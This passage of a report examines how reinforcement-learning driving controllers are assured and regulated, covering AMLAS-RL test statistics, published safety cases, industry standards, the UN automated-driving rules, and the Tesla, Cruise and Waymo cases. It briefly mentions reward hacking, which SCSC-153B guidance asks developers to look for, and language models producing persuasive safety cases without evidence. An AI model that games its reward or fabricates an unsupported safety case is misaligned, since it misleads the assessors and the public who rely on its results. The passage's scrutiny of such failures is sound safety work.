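The reward function, which developers write in stage 4, influences which situations the policy visits in training. It therefore affects the balance of the training data, which developers were supposed to settle in stage 3. Imrie and colleagues plan to study this overlap. Until someone resolves it, an assessor should check that the developer reviewed the training data again after last changing the reward.

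### The delivery vehicle's results

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on the simulated delivery vehicle whose reward function has an unpublished constant. The vehicle has two driven wheels and enough energy for 250 time steps. In each mission, the simulator randomly places the vehicle, its goal, an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The zones represent anything that could damage the cargo, such as radiation.

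The developers tested the trained policy on 1,000 random missions. The verification team then ran 500 random missions and another 250 that started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. Finally, the team used 5,000 simulated missions to build a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour and calculated the same three results from the model.

| | Required | Developers' tests (1,000) | Independent tests (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) | Mathematical model (from 5,000) |
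|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Missions ending in a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The developers decided from their test results that the policy had passed, and handed it over. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise returning to stage 3. An assessor should have stopped the policy earlier, because the developers' tests had not shown that the vehicle met those two requirements.

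The policy completed 602 of 1,000 missions, or 60.2%, against a requirement of 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. To show a rate of at least 60% with 95% confidence, the developers would have needed about 626 successes. If the true rate is 60.4%, more testing would hardly help, because they would need about 40,000 missions for an even chance of showing that it exceeds 60%. With a true rate of 65%, they would need fewer than 300. Developers who expect to prove that they meet a requirement should therefore aim well above it.

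The result near the obstacle is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. With so few missions, the difference between 57.6% and 60.8% could easily be due to chance. The 60% requirement also seems to apply to missions in general, so a lower rate in deliberately difficult missions would not necessarily violate it.

The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the published figures are all averages. An average of 15.94 could mean that no mission exceeded 20 steps, or that three in four spent 21 steps in the zones and the rest hardly any. Near the obstacle, the average is 23.48, so at least one mission broke the limit. An assessor should ask how many missions exceeded 20 steps and how many steps the worst one spent in the zones.

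Even those figures might understate the danger to the cargo, because a test mission ends when the vehicle runs out of energy. If that happens in an unsafe zone, the cargo remains there, but no more steps are added to the count.

The random tests support only the collision requirement. The verification team found 27 collisions in 500 missions, a rate of 5.4% with an upper confidence bound of about 7.4%. For missions that started near the obstacle, it found 19 collisions in 250, which gives an upper bound of about 11%, so the tests do not show that the policy meets the requirement for those starts. The developers reported a rate of 7.56% over 1,000 missions, which would be 75.6 collisions. This may be a typing error, but an assessor should ask for the original counts.

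The table leaves out about a third of the developers' missions. If 60.2% reached the goal and 7.56% hit the obstacle, the remaining 32% must have run out of energy. Successful missions ended with an average of 161 of the 250 energy units left, so they took about 89 steps. The stranded vehicles had nearly three times as long and still did not arrive, which suggests that many of them got stuck or went round in circles. The policy receives 48 range readings but no energy reading, so it cannot respond when energy runs low. An assessor should check the recorded paths to see where the vehicles stopped, since a vehicle stranded in a doorway or on a road could be a hazard.

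### A model built from simulator runs

The last column of the table comes from model checking, in which software calculates exact probabilities in a simplified model of a system. The verification team defined the state at each moment of a mission by the vehicle's status, its remaining energy, and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team then used the 5,000 simulated missions to estimate how likely each state was to follow another.

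The calculation may be exact, but its inputs are estimates from the simulator. If the simulated vehicle turns more sharply than a real one, the model contains the same error. The 60.4% and 60.8% figures both summarize the same simulator, so their close agreement is expected and is not independent evidence.

The model also leaves out the distance to the goal, so it does not distinguish a vehicle that has almost arrived from one on the far side of the area if both have the same energy and the same distances from the hazards. This might not matter for the overall success rate, but it makes the model unreliable for predicting how a particular mission will end. The model can still help find patterns. Imrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that model checking could reveal that a policy tends to stay close to objects on certain routes.

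The published formulas contain a more basic mistake. In the model, status 2 means the vehicle has hit the obstacle and status 3 means it has reached the goal, but the properties to be checked swap the two numbers. As written, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%.

The results are close to those of the ordinary tests, so the software probably used the right labels and the error is only in the paper. An assessor still has to check the model file to confirm this. The file should also show how close to the goal counts as arriving. The published definition requires a distance of exactly zero, which a moving vehicle would almost never reach, so the code must allow some tolerance. A larger tolerance would raise the success rate, and this policy passes by less than one percentage point.

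### A model car and a pedestrian brake

Few complete safety cases are public, partly because they can reveal a design to competitors or attackers. Safety cases for RL components are also difficult to construct, according to *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber Physical System* (2025), which proposes a framework and tries it on three small autonomous vehicles.

Sivakumar published a safety case for an RL policy on the Quanser QCar, a model car for teaching and research. The policy determines how the car crosses a junction without traffic lights, where it meets up to three other cars. These drive either cautiously or aggressively, and the policy is not given this information. The two safety goals from the hazard analysis are to prevent collisions with other vehicles and to prevent unintended acceleration.

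Other researchers had already built and trained the policy, so Sivakumar applied only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS and treated the data, training and verification stages as finished. The safety case has 10 documents and 3 arguments, but it omits the three stages that would contain most of the evidence about an RL policy, including its reward, training conditions and failures in testing. An assessor should not accept this omission, because a developer who has finished training can still hand over the records.

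The safety case requires the car to avoid collisions at least 96% of the time. Its main evidence is four scenarios in which all the cars crossed safely. If each scenario counts as one test, four successes are compatible with a collision rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence. Supporting the 96% figure at the same confidence would take 74 tests without a collision.

Another requirement is that the car performs as expected in every situation within its operating domain. The three other cars each have two driving styles and five possible speeds, and the learning car can turn left, turn right or go straight. Even if every other car held a constant speed, there would be 3,000 combinations (10 × 10 × 10 × 3), of which the safety case covers four. The 96% limit allows one collision in 25 crossings, which is strange in a hazard analysis that treats collisions as life-threatening. An assessor should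 also ask where that limit came from and whether anyone set it before seeing the results.

SMIRK, an emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians, has a far more complete safety case. It does not use RL. A neural network trained on labelled images recognises pedestrians, and the whole system runs in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked through all six stages of AMLAS and published the software with the 34-document safety case. They found that the case was large even though they had deliberately kept the operating domain very small. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a thin safety case for a car that drives all over a city.

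Two of their lessons also apply to RL. First, simulated images are especially weak as negative examples, meaning scenes in which the system should not brake. A simulator contains only the objects that someone has put into it, so its images may reveal few of the false alarms that real objects would cause. Second, the whole team has to agree on the formula for picking the best of several trained models, because it includes decisions about which errors matter most. When an RL developer picks one policy from many candidates, an assessor should ask for the selection formula as well as the reward function.

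### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the car industry's specification for AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, control the data, verify the component, plan how to monitor it in use, and present the result as an assurance argument. For an RL policy, they also have to work out how dataset requirements apply to a simulator, as AMLAS-RL tries to do.

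UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and it lists many topics the case has to consider. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. Bloomfield and colleagues class it as an approach that sets goals and lets the developer choose how to meet them. An assessor can expect a broad safety case from a developer who claims to comply with UL 4600, but still has to judge whether the level of risk is acceptable.

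The most specific advice on RL is in SCSC-153B, a set of objectives from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network. The objectives are not legally binding. The table applies some of them to the delivery vehicle.

| Subject | Guidance for RL | The delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment | Control changes to it, and check that it responds correctly to the policy's actions | Imrie and colleagues treat the simulator as a perfect copy, since no real vehicle exists yet |
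| Reward hacking | Look for loopholes, and consider a separate simulator for evaluation | Both teams apparently used the same simulator |
| Coverage | Count the combinations of situation and action that the tests have tried, and repeat them if the outcome is partly random | No count |
| Use outside training conditions | Monitor whether the real surroundings differ from those in training | Not tested |
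| Incidents | Record enough to reconstruct what the policy did | A plan to record the events around crashes and entries into unsafe zones |

The advice on coverage is hard to apply to a policy with many inputs. If each of the delivery vehicle's 48 range readings could only be "near" or "far", there would already be about 280 trillion combinations, even without counting the actions. Many could never occur, but the rest would still be far too many to test. A developer has to group similar situations, and an assessor should examine the groups, because a dangerous case can go unnoticed in a large group.

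The Safety Critical Systems Club acknowledges that building and maintaining a second simulator for evaluation is expensive and that results from the two simulators may be hard to compare. It suggests making the policy's behaviour explainable instead. For a steering or flight policy, explainability is a poor substitute for a second simulator, because a clear explanation of an action does not show that the simulated physics was right.

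The club also says that its objectives are not yet "proven through use" and are based more on theory than on practice.

### Confirmation bias

The main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. People writing a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look for supporting test results and stop once they have enough. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, is a prominent critic on these grounds and argues that engineers should try to show how a system could be unsafe.

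The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed serious fire hazards.

The developers of the simulated delivery vehicle made a much smaller mistake of the same kind when they accepted a result of 60.2% as proof of at least 60%. A result of 59.8% would have been almost as good as evidence, but they would probably have investigated it.

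Language models could make the problem worse, because they can produce a convincing document without any evidence behind it. Sivakumar had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, write safety cases for three systems. The results were very similar in meaning to the published originals but only moderately accurate. Newer models probably do better, which would make it harder to tell from the writing whether anyone has done the safety work.

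Supporters of safety cases have three main replies. The first is that authors can write down the reasons for doubt as well as for confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call the reasons for doubt defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the bus failed to detect someone in a white coat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, such as all 300 trials having taken place in daylight. The developer then has to answer each doubt with new evidence or a narrower claim. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is wrong.

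A developer's list of doubts helps only if the doubts are serious. Developers who believe in their system may list the doubts they can easily answer. An assessor should therefore make a list of doubts before reading the developer's. If the developer's list lacks an obvious doubt, other parts of the case probably need a closer look too. There is no settled way to turn the remaining doubts into a number, and Bloomfield and colleagues still regard this as a research topic.

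Independent review is the second reply, and AMLAS-RL provides some support for it. The separate team thought to start the vehicle near the obstacle, and those tests exposed clear violations of the limit on time in unsafe zones. But like the developers, the team reported averages where the requirement called for results from individual missions. Reviewers who receive the developers' requirements, simulator and measurements can easily adopt their mistakes, so they should recalculate at least the most important results from the raw data.

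The third reply is to state claims in measurable terms and keep checking them after approval. UL 4600 calls the measurements safety performance indicators. On the factory site, the developer could claim that people step out less than 10 metres ahead of the bus at most once per 1,000 hours. If this happened five times in the first 500 hours, the claim would almost certainly be false, even if the bus had stopped in time each time. The operator could then lower the speed limit before anyone was hurt.

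Such a check is much harder to dismiss than a written doubt, but it depends on what the vehicle can record. If the sensor fails to detect a person, the bus does not brake and its log contains no entry. The operator needs another source for these cases, such as cameras on the buildings or reports from workers who had to get out of the way.

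## How authorities approve learned driving functions and watch them in use

A safety case starts to matter legally when an authority has to act on it. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted two texts on automated driving systems that give authorities new rules for doing so. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 covers the same subject in a form that countries without such approvals, including the United States, can also use.

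### When and where the UN rules apply

Regulation 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it in late 2026. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the Regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. A country can also agree to the Regulation but delay applying it. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

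The GTR, by contrast, puts no duty on a manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US car-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each signatory is expected to start its own national process after the vote. A country that can't adopt the text has to tell the forum why in writing.

Both texts cover only systems that perform the entire driving task. They would not cover the learned cruise controller on Interstate 24, because a human driver steered and watched the road. They apply to a learned steering or speed controller only as part of a complete automated driving system, so nobody would approve it separately.

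Authorities could in future approve an automated driving system as a separate technical unit, as they already approve lamps and tyres. British officials presented first thoughts on this in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they expect it to avoid repeated assessments when several car models use the same system. They also see three difficulties: the requirements are hard to split, a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Withheld information would be a serious problem for a policy trained by RL if the carmaker had to sign a safety case without having seen the reward function.

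### What the manufacturer has to submit

Most traditional vehicle rules set a test and a pass mark. The co-chair of the group that drafted the new rules told the forum in March 2026 that they rely less on such tests than on the manufacturer's processes, its safety case and its reports from the road, as recorded in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page of session reports from the UN Economic Commission for Europe. A manufacturer has to provide:

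- an audited safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks over the system's whole life;
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the test environments are credible;
- a safety case demonstrating that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- arrangements for monitoring the vehicles in use and reporting what happens;
- a device in each vehicle that records safety-relevant data.

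The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must explain how they determine that level, and the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* favours no single approach. This gives manufacturers a lot of freedom in choosing the driver to compare against. At 20 m/s, a modelled driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds covers 15 metres before braking, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers 30. A controller could match the slower driver and fall well short of the faster one, so the assessor should ask what reaction time was assumed before looking at the comparison.

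The draft guidance is more specific in a few places. It suggests judging test coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills needed, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, but acknowledges that none of these is enough alone. In tests with users, manufacturers should include people like those who will use the vehicle, not only engineers. The European Commission proposed encouraging manufacturers to provide calculations that justify the number of participants. For the passage on testing how users respond when the system hands back control, it proposed wording that omits the earlier references to user numbers and statistical methods. An authority that wants a confidence bound for those tests will have to ask for it. The guidance creates no new obligations, and the drafting group hopes it will be formally adopted in March 2027.

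### What the authority can check and refuse

Authorities judge whether the test environments and evidence are suitable, and may require demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR. Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. They choose the scenarios based on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case, so a vague safety case gives them less to test.

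SAE, an engineering association, proposed guidance that would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of each collision during its road tests or the confirmatory tests. If the automated system contributed to a collision, the manufacturer would have to provide evidence before approval that it had dealt with the cause.

This requirement is hard to satisfy for a learned policy. Suppose a car clips a cyclist during testing, the developer adds 10,000 simulated cyclists to the training, and the retrained policy no longer does so in the tested situations. The developer may still not know whether the original policy misjudged the cyclist's speed or had learned to accept small gaps. An assessor could treat the problem as resolved only if the new policy passes variations of those situations that the developer did not train on.

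An authority's strongest power is to refuse approval, and this power belongs mainly to the first authority a manufacturer approaches, because countries that apply a UN Regulation accept each other's approvals. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether one paragraph on the powers of authorities also applied to the countries that receive an approval. The British representative answered that the paragraph applied only to the authority granting the approval. Since manufacturers can normally choose where to apply, the least demanding authority may decide for many countries.

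In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed places where Regulation 185 has a requirement but no provision for assessing it, and others where it has an assessment but no corresponding requirement. Carmakers and suppliers object to a proposal that a single authority should both certify the management system and approve the vehicle, because they expect to have the same procedures certified two or three times. Their concern about cost is reasonable, but if two authorities share the work, the authority that reviews how the company selects its policies may never see the selected policy itself.

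### What the rules ask about learned software

The main duties are the same for a hand-written controller and a learned one, and none is specific to RL. The draft GTR did mention artificial intelligence, and CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), a paper by the associations of parts suppliers and carmakers, dealt with clarifying a statement about its use. But the work list for the second drafting phase includes "end-to-end AI", which suggests that the group has not settled how to treat it.

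End-to-end systems use one AI model for the whole task, from reading the sensors to choosing the action. In October 2026 Japan raised three concerns about them: outsiders can see little of how they reach decisions, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues and then discussing possible requirements before amending the rules. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

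The debate over machine learning in vehicles began before the new rules. In a 2022 discussion recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, preferred supervised learning. When the carmakers asked why, it called this a conservative position. That preference would have counted against RL from the start. In 2023 the carmakers argued that the existing UN rules still worked for machine learning as then used in vehicles.

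### Applicant, assessor and authority

Even under the UN rules, the manufacturer holds most of the evidence and may not want to share it. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) addresses this problem. It describes a procedure for granting permission to test automated vehicles on public roads, and suggests using that procedure as a starting point for full type approval.

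The applicant, usually the developer or operator, provides the vehicle and most of the test results. The authority sets the requirements and decides whether to approve the vehicle. The assessor, which the UN calls a technical service, tests the vehicle and advises the authority. It must be independent of both the applicant and the authority. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that in the United States the applicant often also does the assessor's work.

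The applicant first proposes a list of tests that fits the operating domain. The assessor checks the list against an independent description of the range of tests to expect, and sends it back if something important is missing. The applicant then runs the tests, mostly in simulation, and reports only a rating for each (fail, acceptable, fair or good), keeping the detailed results secret. The assessor runs some of the tests with the real vehicle, choosing those for which the applicant has no result, those whose results look inconsistent, and some others as spot checks.

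A failed test leads to a negative recommendation or to restrictions. For example, if a vehicle fails only in poor light, the assessor may recommend approving it only for use between sunrise and sunset. A rating of "acceptable" counts as a pass but also as a non-conformity, which warns the applicant to improve. The same applies to a result that is worse when the assessor repeats the test.

De Gelder and Op den Camp illustrate this with an invented case of 14 tests. The assessor repeats six of them and gets a worse result than the applicant reported in three, including one failure that the applicant had reported as a pass. Under the procedure, the assessor records these discrepancies but still accepts the applicant's ratings for the other eight tests. An assessor who finds half of the checked results overstated should distrust the unchecked results too, even though the checks were not a purely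 random sample.

A small number of spot checks can miss overstated results. Suppose an applicant reports 1,000 results and has overstated 20 of them. If the assessor repeats 20 tests chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one overstated result is about 33%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 140 physical tests.

A points system is also meant to fail vehicles that only barely pass each test. In the example figures, a vehicle starts with 100 points, loses one to three for each non-conformity, and fails at zero. With one non-conformity per test, a vehicle could lose at most 42 points in 14 tests, so it could not fail this way. In 1,000 tests, it would fail after 34 serious non-conformities at three points each. An authority would have to adjust the starting points to the number of tests.

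For an RL policy, the ratings leave out the information an assessor most needs. The delivery drone that flew around a tree in every run but came too close to it might have been rated "good" for reaching the other side. The assessor can prevent this without access to the weights by agreeing beforehand on what to measure, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle in the worst run.

### Approval before sale, and permission by default

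The main legal systems differ in who has to be convinced before a vehicle goes on the road:

| | Before use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A national authority approves the vehicle type | Authorities can demand corrections or a recall, or withdraw the approval |
| Great Britain | Type approval, with a further authorisation for self-driving under a 2024 law that is not yet fully in use | The government can restrict, suspend or withdraw an authorisation |
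| United States | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls |
| California | The motor vehicle department issues permits for testing and deployment, and a separate commission for carrying passengers | Either body can suspend its permits |

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to their recitals on EUR-Lex, such systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone. Manufacturers must therefore also provide documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its life. The rules initially allowed only small series of up to 1,500 passenger cars of each type per year.

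Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicles covered by type-approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules. They cover data quality, record-keeping and accuracy, so the Commission could one day use them to ask for a training record. Until the Commission adds them to the vehicle rules, a carmaker does not have to show an approval authority that a learned controller meets them.

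Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company has to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act also makes it an offence for that company to withhold information about safety or give false information about it. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

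In the United States, no federal official approves a car before sale. Federal standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and a car could meet all of them with a driving policy that ignores stop signs. NHTSA can act if it finds an unreasonable safety risk, but it usually learns of such risks from crash reports, complaints or its own investigations. Jonathan Morrison became head of NHTSA in September 2025, and its *Report to Congress* notes his view that the agency must not wait for problems to occur.

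NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for automated vehicles, which may include chapters on safety cases, validation and monitoring. The agency is accepting comments on the guidance's topics until July 2027. For the near future, states like California apply the stricter check in the US. California can keep driverless vehicles off its roads until the developer has a permit.

China supported the UN rules and is writing its own national regulation. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working party that this regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer that satisfies the GTR may therefore still have to meet additional requirements in China.

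American self-certification has one real advantage for safety, in that regulators there have years of field data from driverless fleets, while European authorities have had to judge mostly from documents and tests. The drawback is that the public takes part in collecting the data. Approval before sale protects people better against faults that a competent assessor could have found, but does little against rare failures that only millions of miles would reveal. California's permits combine some of both approaches, since a developer can start with a safety driver and a small area and must get permission again before expanding.

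### Tesla's supervised system and the Dutch authority

The most prominent European test of a learned driving function is Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Despite its name, the system counts as driver assistance, because the driver remains responsible. It therefore falls under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which has applied to driver control assistance since September 2024. Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, would not cover it.

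Tesla said Regulation 171 covered only some of the system's functions. For the rest, Tesla relied on an exemption in EU law for new technologies. To use this exemption, a manufacturer must describe the tests it has done and show that the new technology provides at least as much safety as the requirements it departs from. The national authority can then grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. Other member states can accept this approval, and the European Commission decides, after a vote of the member states, whether to authorise it for the whole EU.

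In November 2025 RDW announced that Tesla was due to show in February 2026 that the system met the requirements. According to press reports, the Netherlands approved the system in April 2026. Approval files are normally confidential, so RDW had access to evidence that the public does not have. Outsiders can check the legal route to approval but not the number of tests, their pass marks or the failures.

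Tesla's own figures do not fill this gap. The company reports more than a million kilometres of test driving in Europe. Even if nobody died in that distance, the rule of three would show only that the death rate is below 3 per million kilometres, a limit several hundred times the rate for ordinary traffic in western Europe. A driver was also supervising the software during these tests. To assess the software alone, an assessor would need to know how often the driver intervened and what would have happened otherwise.

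The role of RL is even harder to establish. Tesla describes the system as a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in 2025 that the company's learned simulator could be used for large-scale RL. That remark does not show which parts of the approved version came from RL, what the reward was, or how many candidates Tesla rejected. RDW's decision is therefore good evidence that a large learned system can be approved under European law, but it gives no reason to think that an authority has examined a reward function.

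### What has to be reported after approval

The UN rules require manufacturers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The exact definitions of these terms determine which occurrences an authority learns about.

One reportable event is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, which is a stable stop that the vehicle makes when it can't safely continue. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the text does not require a report under this heading if the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way there. On this reading, a car that stops across a railway line has still reached a mitigated risk condition. The drafting group left the issue of unsafe stopping places for its next phase of work.

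A report also doesn't have to lead to a repair. Under proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but may not always find something to correct. SAE proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it happens and how severe it is. This is sensible for a hand-written system with many small faults. With a learned policy, a single odd manoeuvre may be the first sign of a group of situations that the policy handles badly, and how often it has happened so far is a poor guide to the size of that group.

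Authorities can also watch for near misses, without waiting for crashes. The European Commission tested several warning measures on data from a large American study of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead performed best of the reported measures. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, the crash scored as more dangerous about 88% of the time on this measure, compared with 83% for time to collision.

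These figures are encouraging, but they come from human drivers. A learned controller may keep a perfect distance and still fail in another way, such as misidentifying a stopped fire engine. Such a measure would also produce many false alarms, as the crash monitor on the simulated motorway did. If it showed that near misses had doubled after an update, the authority would have reason to investigate, but it should not judge a vehicle's safety by this measure alone.

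Recording the data is also difficult. Carmakers and suppliers warned in May 2026 that, in lorries, three of the usual triggers for saving data are unreliable signs of a crash. Sudden braking, for example, happens so often that a recorder could not keep the data for several months. If the trigger is wrong, the recorder may not have saved the few seconds of data that an investigator needs.

### Cruise and the missing part of a crash

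An instructive failure of reporting followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres before stopping again.

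California's motor vehicle department met Cruise the next day. The department later said that the video it saw ended with the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full recording ten days after the meeting and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging, preferring to rely on the video to show it.

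Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In a separate criminal settlement, it admitted submitting a false report and paid $500,000.

The car's recording was complete from the start, but regulators could get it only through the company. If the department had been able to download the minute around every collision directly, it would have known about the dragging within hours, whatever Cruise's staff intended. Direct access has drawbacks, because recordings show passers-by and may reveal trade secrets, and a small authority could not review everything a fleet records. Automatically transferring only the data around collisions would avoid most of these problems.

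The case also shows why the definition of a safe stop matters. The dragging happened during the car's fallback manoeuvre, which ended with the car at rest. Under SAE's reading of the UN text, this would not count as a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. The collision would be the reason for a report, which would have to describe everything that followed.

### School buses in Austin

In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing. In the autumn of 2025 a video showed a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta driving round such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, then checked recordings from its bus cameras and reported about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In many cases the cars slowed down or stopped and then drove on.

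Waymo updated the software and in December 2025 filed a recall covering just over 3,000 vehicles. The district reported further violations after the update.

No one was hurt, so crash reports would not have revealed the problem. It was discovered because someone outside the company had cameras where it happened. Waymo's crash statistics were excellent at the time and remained so, but they did not measure this behaviour, which would have put a child crossing in front of the bus in great danger. An authority should therefore ask schools, fire brigades and the police what they have observed, and compare their answers with the manufacturer's reports.

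The further violations matter as much as the first ones because developers usually can't prove that they have fixed a fault in a learned system, whether it was trained by RL or another method. They can show only that the new version did better in tests, whereas an engineer working on ordinary software can often point to the faulty line and show that it has gone. NHTSA can accept a recall as a legal remedy, but the evidence that it works has to come from how the vehicles then drive on the road.

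### Retrained software

UN rules on software updates require the manufacturer to check whether an update affects anything an approval covers and, if it does, to go to the authority first. In 2022 the UN working party took the view that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval is itself subject to approval. A policy frozen before approval fits into this system, but one that keeps learning in each car would produce a new version in every vehicle. The working party had noted by early 2021 that this issue was unresolved.

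Frequent retraining makes the approach harder to sustain. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a certified AI management system, under which authorities would audit how a company handles data, trains and tests models, controls changes and monitors vehicles in use. One stated benefit is that authorities would not have to repeat approvals for model updates.

The proposal would save a lot of repeated work, and an authority that had to examine every weekly update in full would soon be unable to examine any of them properly. But the proposal assumes that a good training procedure reliably produces a good policy, and the evidence does not support this for RL. Driving policies that Jaeger and colleagues trained with the same method and different random seeds ranged widely in quality. The authority could accept the management system for minor updates if the company were required to run a fixed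 set of secret tests on every new version and submit the results before release. A drop in any safety measure would trigger a full assessment.

The second phase of the UN work still has to cover when an update needs a new approval and what to do if an update fails in every vehicle at once. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. For a learned controller, the plan should at least include the previous version of the weights and a tested way of restoring it.

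In the United States, a manufacturer can usually install a new policy without asking NHTSA. If the update corrects a safety defect, the manufacturer must file a recall, even if the cars receive the update over the air. The recall creates a public record of the fault. There is no such record for improvements that the manufacturer does not regard as correcting a defect, and a manufacturer and the regulator may disagree in good faith about whether an update corrects one.

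### Should the rules ask about reinforcement learning?

Many who welcomed the UN rules praised them for being technology-neutral. Siddartha Khastgir, head of safe autonomy research at Warwick, did so in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). He argues that uniform requirements prevent the fragmented national approaches that have caused developers extra work. Pedestrians also have the same interest in being seen whether the software learned by trial and error or an engineer wrote it. And neutral rules stay usable when methods change, whereas a 2018 regulation on labelling training images would be of little use for a policy that learns in a simulator.

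The argument against applying the same tests to every system is that they miss faults typical of one method. In reinforcement learning, a reward function can value two-tenths of a second of driving above a collision, and a developer can train 20 versions that differ by chance and submit the one that happened to score best. A hand-written controller has no reward function, and its developer does not normally choose among chance variants. The UN duties do not oblige a manufacturer to disclose how the reward function weighs collisions or how many versions were trained. Assessors may think to ask, but those who have spent their careers on brakes and headlamps may not know that they should.

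The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can hold all vehicles to the same outcome and still require different evidence. Medical regulators, for example, expect every drug to be safe but ask different questions about a vaccine and a pill. Under the UN rules, approval authorities may require audits and further tests, and they could use these powers to ask for the reward function, the number of rejected candidates and the results for each random seed. However, each authority would have to do this separately, and a manufacturer could apply in a country whose authority does not ask for this evidence.

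In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which had preferred supervised learning four years earlier, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology. Even if the UN group agrees on requirements for end-to-end AI by its January 2029 deadline, countries will need more time to adopt them. Any learned controller approved before then will probably have been judged under rules that do not require its developer to explain what it was rewarded for.

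## What drivers, passengers and fleet buyers can judge

Approval files are usually confidential, so a private buyer has to judge a learned controller from the car's behaviour and published information. A driverless taxi passenger can usually only choose whether to ride. A company ordering 200 vans or a city ordering buses can refuse to sign until the supplier hands over evidence.

### A year without a fault

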